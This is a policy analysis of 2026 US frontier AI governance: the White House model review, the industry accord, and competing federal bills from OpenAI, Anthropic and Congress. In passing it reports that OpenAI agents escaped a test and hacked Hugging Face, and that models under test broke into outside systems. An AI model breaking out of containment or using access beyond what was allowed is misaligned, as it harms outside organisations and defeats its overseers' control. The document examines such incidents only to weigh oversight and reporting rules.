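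The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, identifies several weak points in the order. Developers can decline to take part, officials may define covered models narrowly, and the review may be too short to find the risks. The order also provides no new money. Companies that take part may face awkward questions about how they built and trained a model. Collecting sensitive details of many models in federal systems also creates an attractive target for spies and thieves.

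The law firm Skadden told its clients that the order had no penalty for staying out, but that companies that did so might struggle to win government contracts or become trusted partners (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security*). The order was therefore voluntary in a narrower sense than usual. Within the month, Anthropic found that the government also had stronger ways to persuade companies.

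### Pressure from the government

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class as Mythos, for general use on 9 June, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model. Soon afterwards the administration placed export controls on Fable 5 and its less restricted counterpart, Mythos 5. Export controls normally govern what may go to foreign countries and foreign nationals, but these "effectively" took both models off the market until Anthropic had worked with officials to strengthen the models' security (Forlini, 2026, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*). The administration proposed and decided on the controls itself, using powers it already had.

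This was consistent with the June order, whose promise of no licensing applies only to the section on model review. Another clause preserves every power that agencies already had. Developers now knew what could follow if they refused the voluntary review. OpenAI worked closely with the government before it launched GPT-5.6 on 9 July, and on 21 July Google said that it had given officials early access to a cybersecurity model. Either company might have cooperated anyway, since CAISI already had testing agreements with both.

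BBB National Programs' *Voluntary Review Is Not the Same Thing as AI Accountability* argues that early access for officials should not count as accountability. The organisation runs self-regulation programmes for other industries, so it has an interest in this distinction, but the distinction is sound. In June, officials could examine a company's model and stop its release, while outsiders had no settled way to examine the officials' reasons.

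Earlier in the year, the Pentagon had clashed with Anthropic because it found the company too restrictive, the opposite of officials' complaint in June. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose, and Anthropic would not lift two restrictions in its terms, on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons. In late February the Pentagon moved to label the company a supply-chain risk, which threatened its business with military contractors as well as with the government, and Anthropic went to court.

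People disagree about which side had the better claim in the Pentagon dispute. A private company's terms of service, which the public never voted on, are a strange place to settle how an elected government may wage war. But a supplier may normally refuse a sale, and punishing one for its conditions may discourage others from setting any. Security Boulevard's *AI Governance by Terms of Service Is Not Governance at All* (2026) concludes that legislators should write the limits themselves, because terms of service and voluntary pledges give way under commercial and geopolitical pressure.

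These episodes make the influence of companies harder to judge. When Anthropic commented on the government's draft framework that summer, it was advising officials who had recently suspended its products. Outsiders have not seen the comments, so they can't tell whether Anthropic said what it thought was wise or what it thought was safe to say.

### The framework that the public has not seen

The White House announced on Monday 3 August that it had finished the framework on time, but would not disclose its contents. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had given feedback on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*. The day after the announcement, officials went through the text at the White House with a larger group that included Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and some smaller firms. Uninvited companies and the public had to rely on the press for information about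 it.

The known details of the framework come from people briefed at that meeting, who spoke to Axios for *Inside Trump's AI framework*. The framework covers closed models, whose developers keep control of the files that make them run, if the models have "state-of-the-art" abilities and pose national security risks. It reportedly defines neither condition clearly. It does not cover open models, whose files anyone can download. Officials encouraged companies to submit models close to their finished form. Several officials from different parts of the administration share the review. During the review, the model is kept in a high-security environment with detailed logs of who uses it, and the developer's own employees have limited access.

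The limit on employees' access matters because companies often use a new model internally for weeks or months before they sell it, and most release rules don't cover that period. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, connects the limit to an incident that July, when OpenAI's agents, some of them running on an unreleased model, escaped a test and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. Restricting internal use would be a real concession by the large developers, if the reports are right and the restriction applies in practice. But the review covers only the last month or so before release, and by then employees may have been using earlier versions for some time.

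People who might have been expected to agree are divided over the exclusion of open models. It spares open developers a delay, which could help those trying to catch up. Some of them still fear that customers will prefer closed models with informal government approval, and companies working with open models did not know whether they could volunteer one for review. The exclusion also covers the strong open models from the Chinese companies Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, which worry Washington most. Officials could answer that a Chinese company would never volunteer for an American review, so including open models would burden only American companies. But an early look is worth more for open models, because developers cannot withdraw them after release as they can closed ones.

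The strongest argument for secrecy concerns the tests. They presumably contain hacking problems that would be useful to hackers, and a foreign government could infer from the threshold roughly what the NSA considers dangerous. If a test were published, a developer could train a model to do badly on it and so escape review. Companies will also share an unreleased product more readily if details of the arrangement are kept from their rivals.

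These reasons don't justify everything the White House has withheld. The order classifies the tests but not the framework, and the official who defended the decision to Axios gave no security reason, saying only that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". Publishing the definition of a covered model, the list of officials who conduct the review or the rules for choosing trusted partners would not help anyone break into a computer. The argument about gaming the tests is also weak, because officials may share the classified threshold with developers, who have the most reason to stay just below it. Developers need to know the threshold to decide what to submit, but that is a poor reason to withhold it from everyone else, including members of Congress with security clearances and independent evaluators.

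Supporters and opponents of stronger regulation both criticized the secrecy. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called it "baffling". Americans for Responsible Innovation, which campaigns for stronger rules, objected that a rulebook known only to the companies it covers cannot protect the public. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, who wants lighter regulation, feared that officials were secretly building an arbitrary licensing system. Representative Trahan, a sponsor of one of the federal bills, wanted a civilian agency to do the work where people could question it.

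Critics who think the review is too weak and critics who think it is too strong both need to see the text to show that they are right. By Buchanan and Keohane's test of legitimacy, four months of refusing to release it count against the framework.

### The White House accord of 29 September

The accord began with a company. Zuckerberg sat next to House Speaker Mike Johnson at a state dinner for China's president, Xi Jinping, on 24 September, and the two discussed worries about AI regulation. *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump's AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026) traces the idea to that evening. According to NDTV's retelling, *How State Dinner Chat Led To Big Tech's New AI Pact* (2026), Zuckerberg then approached Jensen Huang about principles that the large companies could all accept and sent a draft to other executives, whom Huang helped to win over. Five days after the dinner, Trump and six executives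 signed a text of about 300 words, which became public that day.

OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, signed for his company, and chief executives signed for the other five companies. People from Microsoft and Amazon attended but did not sign, Stan (2026) reported in *'This is a start': Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*. The leaders of the chip maker AMD and the defence software company Palantir also attended without signing, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*.

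Each company is to have four layers of control:

1. Internal controls that monitor what its models can do during training and use, especially in hacking, biology and chemistry, and that keep them from breaking into other systems.
2. An internal team that makes sure these controls work and that someone fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator that assesses whether the controls are "operating as intended".
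4. An independent committee of the board of directors that receives reports from the other three and sees that the company acts on them.

This structure is sensible, and adopting all four parts would be a real improvement for a company that had none of them. But the company decides what its controls are intended to do, so an auditor asked whether they operate as intended could give a clean report even if the controls are far too weak. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord has no common testing method and no auditor appointed by the government. The companies are to meet regularly and agree on standards among themselves.

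Read as a whole, the accord commits its signers to establishing the four layers, but each company chooses the standard and the date. One sentence says that companies "should" establish them, which reads like advice (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). At the end, the signers state more firmly that "each of our companies are committed to doing this", whether or not anyone requires it (The Western Journal, 2026, *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*). Trump called the accord "morally binding", but there is no penalty for a company that never establishes the layers.

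In an August call with Trump, Zuckerberg opposed an independent oversight body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, the private organisation that polices American stockbrokers, according to a Politico report that 24h relays in *Dấu ấn Mark Zuckerberg trong thỏa thuận AI của Nhà Trắng*. A month later he drafted an alternative without such a body. The timing makes this look like an attempt to get ahead of something stricter, but it could equally reflect his publicly stated view that each company should set its own pace. He described the accord as "a start" that the whole industry could accept. Vice President JD Vance had voiced the opposite suspicion, that calls for tougher rules could be a "Trojan horse" for companies that stood to gain from them.

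Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, the best-known advocate of slowing development among the signers, also called the accord only "a start". Sacks wrote that the companies were now "accepting responsibility" for safety. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, took this to mean that Sacks considered the job done. The accord's text allows both readings, since it includes the remark that turning these steps into law "may make sense" later.

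### The 2023 precedent

The Biden administration had tried this in July 2023, when it announced voluntary commitments from seven companies. The White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* lists the companies as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The eight commitments included testing the safety and security of models before releasing them. They were to last until regulations covered "substantially the same issues", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* (2023).

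No such federal regulation ever came, so the 2023 commitments still apply by their own terms. Four of the companies behind the 2026 accord (Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) had already promised in those commitments to test their models. In the summer of 2026, three of the four disclosed that models under test had broken into other organisations' systems. The companies did build testing programmes, so this doesn't prove that the 2023 pledge was useless. But the break-ins happened during testing, which shows that a company can keep a promise to test and still cause the harm that testing is meant to prevent.

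The Biden White House negotiated the first pledge with the companies, whereas Zuckerberg drafted the second. Furchtgott-Roth and Arner complained in *Artificial Intelligence Meets Artificial Regulation* that calling the first pledge "voluntary" was misleading because officials had probably pressured reluctant firms. Nobody has made that complaint about the second. Accepting the companies' draft gets a government faster agreement, but less than it could get by negotiating for things the companies would rather not give.

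### Can anyone enforce the accord?

The most likely enforcer is the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which can act against deceptive business practices. It would have to show that a company made a claim about something that mattered to consumers' choices, and that the claim was likely to mislead reasonable consumers. When the 2023 commitments appeared, the law firm Kelley Drye argued in *Those AI Commitments from the Tech Companies Aren’t “Just Voluntary”* (2023) that the FTC and the states could treat a broken pledge as deception. Furchtgott-Roth and Arner noted with alarm that an unnamed FTC official had told the *Washington Post* much the same.

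Under the 2026 accord, an FTC case would depend on the firmly worded sentence at the end. A company that said it was committed to outside audits but had no intention of commissioning any would have made a false statement about its plans. It would be much harder to pursue a company that was merely slow, because it had promised no date, or one that hired a lenient auditor. The FTC would also need evidence that customers relied on the accord or would have relied on it.

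Under Trump, the FTC has cut back on cases about what AI products can do while continuing those about false claims, according to Holland & Knight's *A Look At The FTC's Current Approach To AI Regulation*. A case over a broken safety promise would be about false claims. The White House told the agency in 2025 to review investigations that might burden AI innovation. But in September the FTC's chair, Andrew Ferguson, questioned the sincerity of firms that ask for safety rules while seeking antitrust exemptions so that they can agree to limit development, as Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reported. In October the FTC confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI, reportedly for documents on safety incidents and safeguards, in an investigation that began before the accord. The agency can therefore investigate, but it would be enforcing an accord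 that the president regards as his own. State attorneys general, who don't answer to him, have similar laws.

Lina Khan, who chaired the FTC under Biden, did not think enforcement would make the accord work. She called self-regulation by big technology companies "a proven failure" and wanted Congress to act, according to ABC News' *Former FTC Chair Khan dismisses 'constitution' signed by AI leaders to self-police* (2026). Companies that keep the accord may also face antitrust claims. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) warns that competitors risk such claims when they meet regularly to set standards. Plaintiffs have already sued over alleged coordination to "pace" AI development.

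On the day of the signing, Trump said he was considering a ten-member committee to oversee AI safety, but he named no members and did not explain what it would do. On 4 October he announced a "Super Intelligence Force" of four senior officials, including Ferguson. It is to consult consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations, infrastructure operators and AI companies, a much wider group than saw the August framework. It must report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days, by about the start of February 2027. Its announced task does not include checking whether the six companies have kept their commitments. The audits go to each company's own board, so a company could complete or fail one without anyone outside knowing.

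## What happens when an AI company writes the bill?

The September accord has no legal force. OpenAI and Anthropic, two of its signatories, had already proposed federal laws that would bind them and their competitors. Their proposals are easiest to judge by comparing them with the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill on the same subject.

OpenAI's proposal came first, on 2 June 2026. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (OpenAI, 2026), a nine-page blueprint, centers on "reverse federalism", the idea that Congress should copy what the California, New York and Illinois laws have in common into a federal statute, then stop states from regulating the same risks. Eight days later Anthropic (2026) published its Advanced AI Framework, which lists duties for developers and options for how the government could block dangerous models. By October Anthropic had turned part of that framework into a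 draft bill and shown it privately to a few congressional offices. Politico obtained the text and reported on it on 16 October, and CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* relays that report.

The FRONTIER Act grew out of the Great American AI Act, a discussion draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released in the first week of June. Obernolte had spent months looking for a Democrat willing to override state AI laws, and Trahan wrote that Mythos's hacking ability persuaded her to join him, according to LawAI. The draft would have overridden state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). On 23 July the two introduced a narrower bill, H.R. 9925, as the FRONTIER Act.

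### The three texts side by side

| | OpenAI's blueprint | Anthropic's June framework and October draft | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Frontier developers, with no figures; pre-release tests only for "the most capable" models | Framework: developers of models above 10²⁵ operations that earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations, with more duties above $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in AI spending over three years, and most above $5 billion and $10 billion |
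| Who tests | CAISI before release, once it has the capacity; private auditors yearly | Draft: the developer, then outside evaluators who register with the Commerce Department | The developer; a private auditor yearly; for the largest, a verifier with a Commerce licence at least every six months |
| Who pays the tester | The developer hires the auditor; no rule on payment | Draft: the developer, if pay does not depend on the result. Framework: suggests public or pooled money | The developer, which may not tie an auditor's pay to the result |
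| Who can stop a release | Only the developer | Draft: a federal judge, at Commerce's request, on a foreseeable and imminent risk of over 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | The Secretary of Commerce, on an imminent risk of similar size; courts review later |
| What state law survives | Laws on other subjects, such as child safety | Draft: laws outside risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting | July: much the same as Anthropic's draft. November: stricter state laws survive too |
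| Penalties | "Enforceable consequences", with no amounts | Framework: fines that grow with repeat violations and global revenue | Up to $1 million per violation per day; $10 million for defying an emergency order, with prison for wilful violations |

The size tests matter for laboratories that spend heavily before they sell anything. Anthropic's framework covers developers that meet either a revenue or a spending test, while the US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) requires both. Under the bill, a laboratory that spent $20 billion over three years and earned $40 million would not need a yearly audit, although it would still have to publish a report on each model it deployed and tell the government about accidents. Officials could raise the bill's thresholds by regulation but not lower them. This limit is strange because, as Anthropic's framework acknowledges, developers may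 learn to build dangerous models with less computing power.

The break-in at Hugging Face in July is a good test of the reporting rules, because some of the OpenAI agents involved were running on an unreleased model. OpenAI's blueprint, written the month before, would require reports on incidents "involving deployed models", so OpenAI might not have had to report all of the accident. Under Anthropic's June framework, a loss of control had to be reported only if it caused death or injury, and the deadline was 15 days. The FRONTIER Act covers any loss of control of a frontier model and sets a deadline of 72 hours. Anthropic moved closer to the Act in its October draft, which would require a report when a model breaks containment and gets into outside systems.

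### One uncertain model under three laws

Suppose a company with $20 billion in yearly revenue is two weeks from releasing a model. Outside testers find that the model sometimes gives untrained people useful help in making a dangerous pathogen, although the company's safeguards block most attempts. The testers estimate a one in twenty chance that, within the next year, the model will contribute to an attack that kills more than 50 people. The company estimates one in two hundred, and nobody can settle the disagreement before the release date.

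Under OpenAI's blueprint, CAISI could recommend stronger safeguards. The company would have to publish the findings and its response, and could then release the model on schedule. If CAISI missed its deadline because it lacked staff or computers, the company could release the model without penalty. OpenAI would also bar federal agencies from using frontier systems that have had no recognised safety evaluation, but that ban would not apply to a model CAISI had already evaluated. Officials who wanted stronger safeguards would have to rely on publicity or on powers outside the plan, such as the export controls they used against Anthropic in June.

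Under Anthropic's draft, the outside evaluator would have 72 hours to alert Commerce if it found an "imminent enumerated risk". A one-in-twenty chance of catastrophe over a year might not count. To act anyway, Commerce would have to persuade a federal judge in Washington. Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter thezvi, read the draft as requiring officials to show that no alternative would prevent the catastrophe. On his reading, the judge would not defer to the officials' judgment and would weigh the harm to the developer. In this case the company would offer an extra filter as its alternative, and the government would probably lose. Its lawyers might well decide not to file.

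The FRONTIER Act gives the government its best chance. It defines an imminent catastrophic risk as one that is "present or impending", and the underlying risk need only be "foreseeable and material". The danger must therefore be close, even if the attack is not. A one-in-twenty chance two weeks before release arguably qualifies, though the company would dispute whether it is "material", which the bill does not define.

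The Secretary of Commerce could then issue a provisional order, without notice if there was no time to give it. The company would have ten days to ask for a hearing, at which the Secretary would have to show adequate evidence. A provisional order would last at most 45 days and a final one 90, so the Secretary could hold the model for up to 135 days before having to make a new finding. Except on constitutional claims, no court could review the provisional order until a final one replaced it. A judge could overturn the final order only if it was arbitrary or unlawful. Defying it would cost up to $10 million a day, about 18 per cent of this company's daily revenue.

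The Secretary could also do nothing. A verifier that finds an imminent risk must refer the model within 72 hours, but the Secretary, a political appointee who may be on good terms with the company, has the final say and doesn't have to issue an order. The bill's standard for ordinary cases is also looser than it sounds, because a developer's safeguards are adequate if the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. If the feared attack would kill 1,000 people, a one-in-twenty chance of it amounts to 50 expected deaths. The verifier would have to compare those deaths with, say, the lives that faster drug research might save, and two honest verifiers could easily disagree about the comparison.

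### Preemption before the tests exist

The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a think tank, reviewed OpenAI's blueprint provision by provision, and its main criticism was about timing. Congress can void state laws on the day a statute passes, but the tests, definitions and qualified assessors that the federal system needs would take years to build. Some of the tests, such as those for loss of control, have no agreed method yet. If preemption came first, the state laws would be gone before the federal system could work.

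OpenAI's wording only partly resolves this. It would override state laws "with this comprehensive federal framework in place", which could mean once the framework is working or merely once it is enacted. OpenAI also wants Congress to give CAISI new duties gradually, which would lengthen the gap between state and federal oversight if preemption took effect at the start. Delaying preemption until the federal tests were running would be an easy fix.

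The July version of the FRONTIER Act has the same fault. Its clause on state laws has no delayed start, but developers would have a year to publish safety frameworks and commission their first audits. The largest developers would not need a verifier until a year after the Commerce Department licensed one with the capacity to take them on. During that first year, the duties California imposes on developers could be void, with little to replace them.

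The institute also objected that the evaluator could not block a release, and that the deadline makes the requirement only as strong as CAISI's capacity. OpenAI wrote that no single laboratory should decide the pace of AI, yet it would leave each release decision to the laboratory that built the model. One argument for doing so is that CAISI, which hired and fired a director within days in April, is not an obvious choice to hold a veto over every new model. But the institute counted only about five frontier laboratories, few enough that the government could run the assessments itself, perhaps faster and more independently than a new private industry.

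OpenAI's plan includes no power to block, so it relies heavily on liability after harm occurs. Under the plan, the law should not give developers "blanket safe harbors", but this wording would still permit narrower protection, and the plan offers no legal standard. OpenAI and Anthropic had disagreed about liability in Illinois, where OpenAI supported and Anthropic opposed SB 3444, a bill to limit what developers would owe for catastrophic harm.

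### How Anthropic's bill differed from Anthropic's framework

In June Anthropic said Congress should override state law only with a federal regime at least as strong as "the strongest measures proposed in this framework". Alex Bores, who sponsored New York's RAISE Act, argued that the October draft did not meet this condition and so should not have overridden any state law.

Bores was right about blocking models. One option in the June framework would let an agency act when an evaluation found a "significant risk" of catastrophic harm despite the developer's safeguards. Imminent harm was only a reason to allow temporary measures before a court had ruled. The October draft allowed blocking only when the harm was imminent. The testers in the example above could plausibly call their model's risk significant, so the June option might have stopped a release that the October draft would allow.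 Requiring a judge was consistent with Anthropic's June framework, which listed court enforcement as an option, but raising the standard of proof was a retreat.

The evaluators are another weak point. In June Anthropic suggested exploring whether to license them, pay them from a common fund and assign them to developers at random, because companies might otherwise shop for the most lenient one. The draft only required them to register. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called licensing the bare minimum, since evaluators would otherwise compete to give laboratories the cheapest and least bothersome review. The FRONTIER Act licenses verifiers, and officials must revoke a verifier's licence if models it passed turn out to be inadequately protected, unless it had warned of the problem. The act also makes licensed verifiers nearly immune from lawsuits over catastrophes,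 which gives them less reason to be careful.

Bullock called the draft "pretty reasonable" and said it was more than other frontier laboratories had offered. He preferred its provisions on evaluators' access to information and on keeping evaluators employed continuously. But he complained that it was weaker than a compromise bill from July, even though political support for regulation had grown.

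Calvin was angrier. His most serious charge was that one clause, as he read it, would stop states from enforcing laws or court orders that suspend a model to protect their residents. That would preempt much more than reporting rules. By October, thezvi noted, eight states were suing OpenAI and seeking an order against further testing of advanced models until it had adequate safeguards. If Calvin's reading is correct, a federal law on Anthropic's terms could have blocked such an order. The FRONTIER Act grants an exclusive power to halt models on grounds of catastrophe, but that exclusivity binds only federal officials, and the act preserves state laws that apply to everyone.

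Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied in a public post that the same newsletter reproduced. He said the draft translated the framework's ideas into legislative language because policymakers had asked what those ideas would look like as a bill. He said it preserved state common law on liability, along with child protection and whistleblower laws, and resolved ambiguity in the states' favour. He added that Anthropic would revise the preemption language to make clearer that states keep a role in setting standards for evaluators and in regulating a laboratory's ability to shut down a model. He said the draft had copied California's thresholds, and agreed it was probably time to look at them again.

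The promise on liability does not fully answer Calvin's objection. Under common law, a family can sue for damages after a disaster, but Cimino's post did not say whether states could still seek court orders to prevent one.

### A judge before or a judge after

Cimino defended the high bar for blocking a model as a guard against abuse, but added that it must not be so high that the government never uses the power. Bullock prefers the FRONTIER Act but made a better case for limiting the government's powers. He argued that emergency shutdowns and broad rulemaking are the powers a president could most easily turn against a company he disliked, so someone who takes AI risk seriously might still want to limit them.

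Anthropic had reason to worry after its dispute with the Pentagon and the June export controls, which kept its most advanced models off the market for nearly three weeks. Under the FRONTIER Act, a hostile Secretary could impose a similar block for 45 days before a company could bring an ordinary court challenge. A company about to launch a product might make concessions under the mere threat of an order.

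Cimino had compared the draft to workplace safety law, but Mowshowitz answered that frontier AI should not follow that model. He argued that mistakes about AI may be impossible to undo, so the government should stop the model first and argue afterwards. He also pointed out that the evaluator, which the laboratory picks, may be the government's only source of information inside the company. But his description of workplace law slightly helps the other side. Under that law, officials can get a temporary restraining order from a judge without notice to the employer, so requiring a court order need not be slow. In Anthropic's draft, the standard of proof would be a bigger obstacle than having to go to court.

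Cimino also said that the draft would leave export controls and other national security powers in place. But Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI* summarises a Politico report that the draft would forbid any other department or officer to halt a model on its own. If officials keep the export controls, a hostile president could repeat what happened in June, so the draft would offer little protection against abuse. Taking the controls away would give real protection, but the government would lose its quickest tool. Anthropic has to choose between these options before anyone can judge the bargain.

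The June framework handled emergencies better than the October draft. It would have let the agency impose a temporary halt, which would end after a set period unless a court upheld it. The government could act on a growing danger before proving its case, and the company would not have to rely on the goodwill of the official who had stopped its model. The FRONTIER Act comes close to this. Having a judge review the halt after, say, ten days would address much of Bullock's worry about the executive.

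Mowshowitz concluded that Anthropic had put its business interests first. The draft does favour a company that the government had recently suspended, but the arguments for the draft could still be right. Anthropic's record elsewhere is also mixed. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Breaks With Peers on Massachusetts AI Safety Bill* reports that it disagreed with other technology companies over a state proposal for outside evaluations every four months. But Anthropic's federal draft overrides state rules on outside audits, so it would probably have voided such a law.

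### A ceiling becomes a floor

What happens to state law has divided people more than anything else in these bills. The sponsors' *Section-by-Section Summary*, from Rep. Trahan's office, names California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as the laws the July clause targets. On 19 November Trahan released a new summary in which the clause would become a floor, overriding only state laws that are less protective. She had not released the full text when Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) described the change ten days later.

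The federal 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents would replace California's 15-day deadline. A Massachusetts law requiring evaluations every four months would remain in force. A state law that set a 24-hour deadline but counted fewer events as incidents would be harder to compare, because it would be more protective in one respect and less so in another. Trahan's summary leaves open who would decide, a question that Broadband Breakfast put to a panel on preemption.

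Industry objects that a floor leaves developers with the same patchwork of laws they face now. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which states enacted 131. It estimated that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, including about $561 billion in extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI. That estimate depends on the group's own assumptions and covers state AI laws in general, whereas the FRONTIER Act concerns a few frontier developers. They can probably manage three reporting laws that already resemble one another.

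The political argument for a ceiling is more serious. Cimino noted that some members of Congress are reluctant to pass any AI law that does not constrain regulation. A floor would add federal duties and offer industry little in return. The Democratic victories in November make a ceiling less necessary to pass a bill in the House, but a Senate filibuster or presidential veto could still block a bill without one.

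### What private circulation changes

The public could read OpenAI's blueprint and the first Obernolte–Trahan draft from the start. Within weeks, the Institute for Security and Technology had critiqued the blueprint in detail. On 16 June, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states signed a letter against the draft's three-year freeze, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The July bill confined preemption to three subjects but also dropped the time limit. In a statement published by Rep. Obernolte's office, Representative Scott Peters credited the improvements to comments from researchers and civil society groups. Sponsors tend to praise their own consultations, but the text did change after the public criticism.

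Until Anthropic's draft leaked, only the congressional offices that the company chose could comment on it. Critics then found the problems with state courts, evaluators and blocking in one weekend, and Anthropic promised to rewrite the preemption clause within days. The offices might have found these faults anyway, since they employ lawyers and had a competing bill to compare it with, but nobody outside could know whether they had.

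Anthropic's private bill differed from the framework it had published in June on the points that mattered most, such as what the government must show to block a model. Someone who had read only the framework would have believed that Anthropic was asking for stronger powers than it had put in its bill. Anthropic could reasonably point out that it had published its ideas and that members of Congress routinely discuss unfinished text in private. But publishing principles is a poor substitute for publishing the text, because only the text contains the standard of proof and the exceptions.

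Advocacy groups also sometimes comment on bills in private. In September, while Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a separate AI safety bill, Semafor reported that both frontier laboratories and advocacy groups were giving Senate staff comments on a draft the public had not seen. Including critics made the process more balanced than consulting only companies, but it still left out state legislators, smaller developers and anyone else without a copy.

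Timing makes the difference larger. Congress was out of session when Anthropic's draft leaked, so critics had weeks to examine it before anyone could introduce it. Mowshowitz feared its backers would try to pass such a bill in the short session after the election. If the text had first appeared then, inside a large spending bill, a weekend of scrutiny might have come too late.

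## What do companies ask for in industrial policy, and who gains?

The bills discussed so far would restrict AI companies, at least on paper, while industrial policy gives them benefits such as money, electricity and customers. That changes how far officials should rely on their advice. A developer that warns officials about a model's hacking ability may have mixed motives, but it knows things they can't easily learn elsewhere. When a company advises on a subsidy it would receive, the main question is whether public money would lead to more building than would have happened anyway. Government economists are well able to study that. The company knows whether it would build without help, but if it would, it has little reason to say so.

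| Tool | How it works | Who has proposed it | What the public could lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax credit | The Treasury pays back part of what an owner spends on building | OpenAI | The credit, even if the project needed no help |
| Loan guarantee | The government repays lenders if the borrower can't | OpenAI, for manufacturers | The unpaid debt |
| Power and permitting | Faster approval and public money for power plants and lines | OpenAI | Tax money, and some regulatory protection |
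| Procurement | Agencies buy AI, or subsidise people's access to it | OpenAI | The price, and some independence from the supplier |
| Ownership stake | The government holds shares in AI companies | OpenAI; Senator Sanders would make it compulsory | Impartial regulation |
| Wealth fund | A public fund invests and pays the returns to citizens | OpenAI; Anthropic, as an option | Money, if AI shares fall |

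### Widening the chip credit

In 2022 Congress created the Advanced Manufacturing Investment Credit to bring chip-making back to the United States. The credit first covered 25 per cent of the cost of a chip factory, and Congress later raised it to 35 per cent. In a letter on 27 October 2025, OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, asked the White House to work with Congress to extend the credit to AI data centres, makers of AI servers and grid components such as transformers, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Asks US to Expand Chips Tax Credit to AI Data Centers* (2025). Latitude Media reported that he also asked for lighter energy regulation, as part of a plan to add 100 gigawatts of power, and for fewer barriers to "government adoption" of AI.

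Altman defended the request as a way to rebuild American industry, from chip factories to steel, and said this would "help everyone in our industry" (Business Day, 2025). That may be true, but most of the taxpayers who would fund it work in other industries.

Congress has not taken up the idea. Leddy's *Bipartisan push for semiconductor credit extension, expansion* describes two bills that would widen the credit, one to chip-making materials and the other to chip-making in space. Neither would add data centres. The credit also excludes projects that begin construction after 31 December 2026, as PolicyRisk's *Title 26, Internal Revenue Code* explains, so OpenAI now needs an extension as well as a wider definition.

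### A $10 billion data centre

Suppose Congress did both, and a company spent $10 billion on a data centre. The credit would be $3.5 billion if the whole amount qualified. Land would not qualify, because the credit covers only property that loses value with use, so if $1 billion of that spending went on land, the credit would be $3.15 billion.

Under the U.S. Code, the credit goes to the taxpayer that puts the property into service, which for OpenAI's computing is often another company. In a letter to Altman, Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, cites almost $100 billion of borrowing to build data centres for OpenAI, which left partners such as Oracle and CoreWeave with the debt (Warren, 2026). OpenAI would gain only if the owner charged it less. If the two had already signed a fixed-price contract, the owner could keep all $3.5 billion. The owner could benefit even if it owed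 no tax, because companies can treat the credit as a tax payment and the Treasury refunds any excess (Federal Register, 2024).

The bigger uncertainty is how much investment the credit would add. Suppose companies build ten of these data centres with the credit and would have built eight without it. The public spends $35 billion and gets two extra data centres, at $17.5 billion each. A 35 per cent credit costs more than the investment it adds whenever fewer than 35 per cent of the projects depended on it.

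OpenAI's plans suggest that the share could be low, since it had committed to about $1.4 trillion of spending over eight years with no such credit in place. But Warren calculated that these commitments exceeded its projected revenue by up to $300 billion, so some of the building may not happen without help. A subsidy is most likely to make a difference when a company's finances are weak, which is also when the public is most likely to pay for a building that ends up without a tenant.

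An independent analyst would need to see the contract between owner and tenant, both companies' investment plans with and without the credit, and any state tax breaks for the same site. Most of this is confidential. Outsiders can still do some of the analysis. For example, Rhodium Group's *Manufacturing Growth and Grid Modernization* modelled the effects of extending a different manufacturing credit to transformers and advanced power lines. Congress could obtain the confidential information by requiring companies to disclose it in order to receive the credit.

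### The "backstop" dispute

A loan guarantee looks cheaper than a tax credit because the government pays nothing at first. The government promises to repay lenders if the borrower defaults, so they charge less interest. If it guarantees $7 billion of borrowing for the same data centre, with a one-in-ten chance of default and half the money recoverable, the expected cost is $350 million, a tenth of the cost of the credit. But defaults would tend to happen together, because a fall in demand for AI would hurt many data centres at once.

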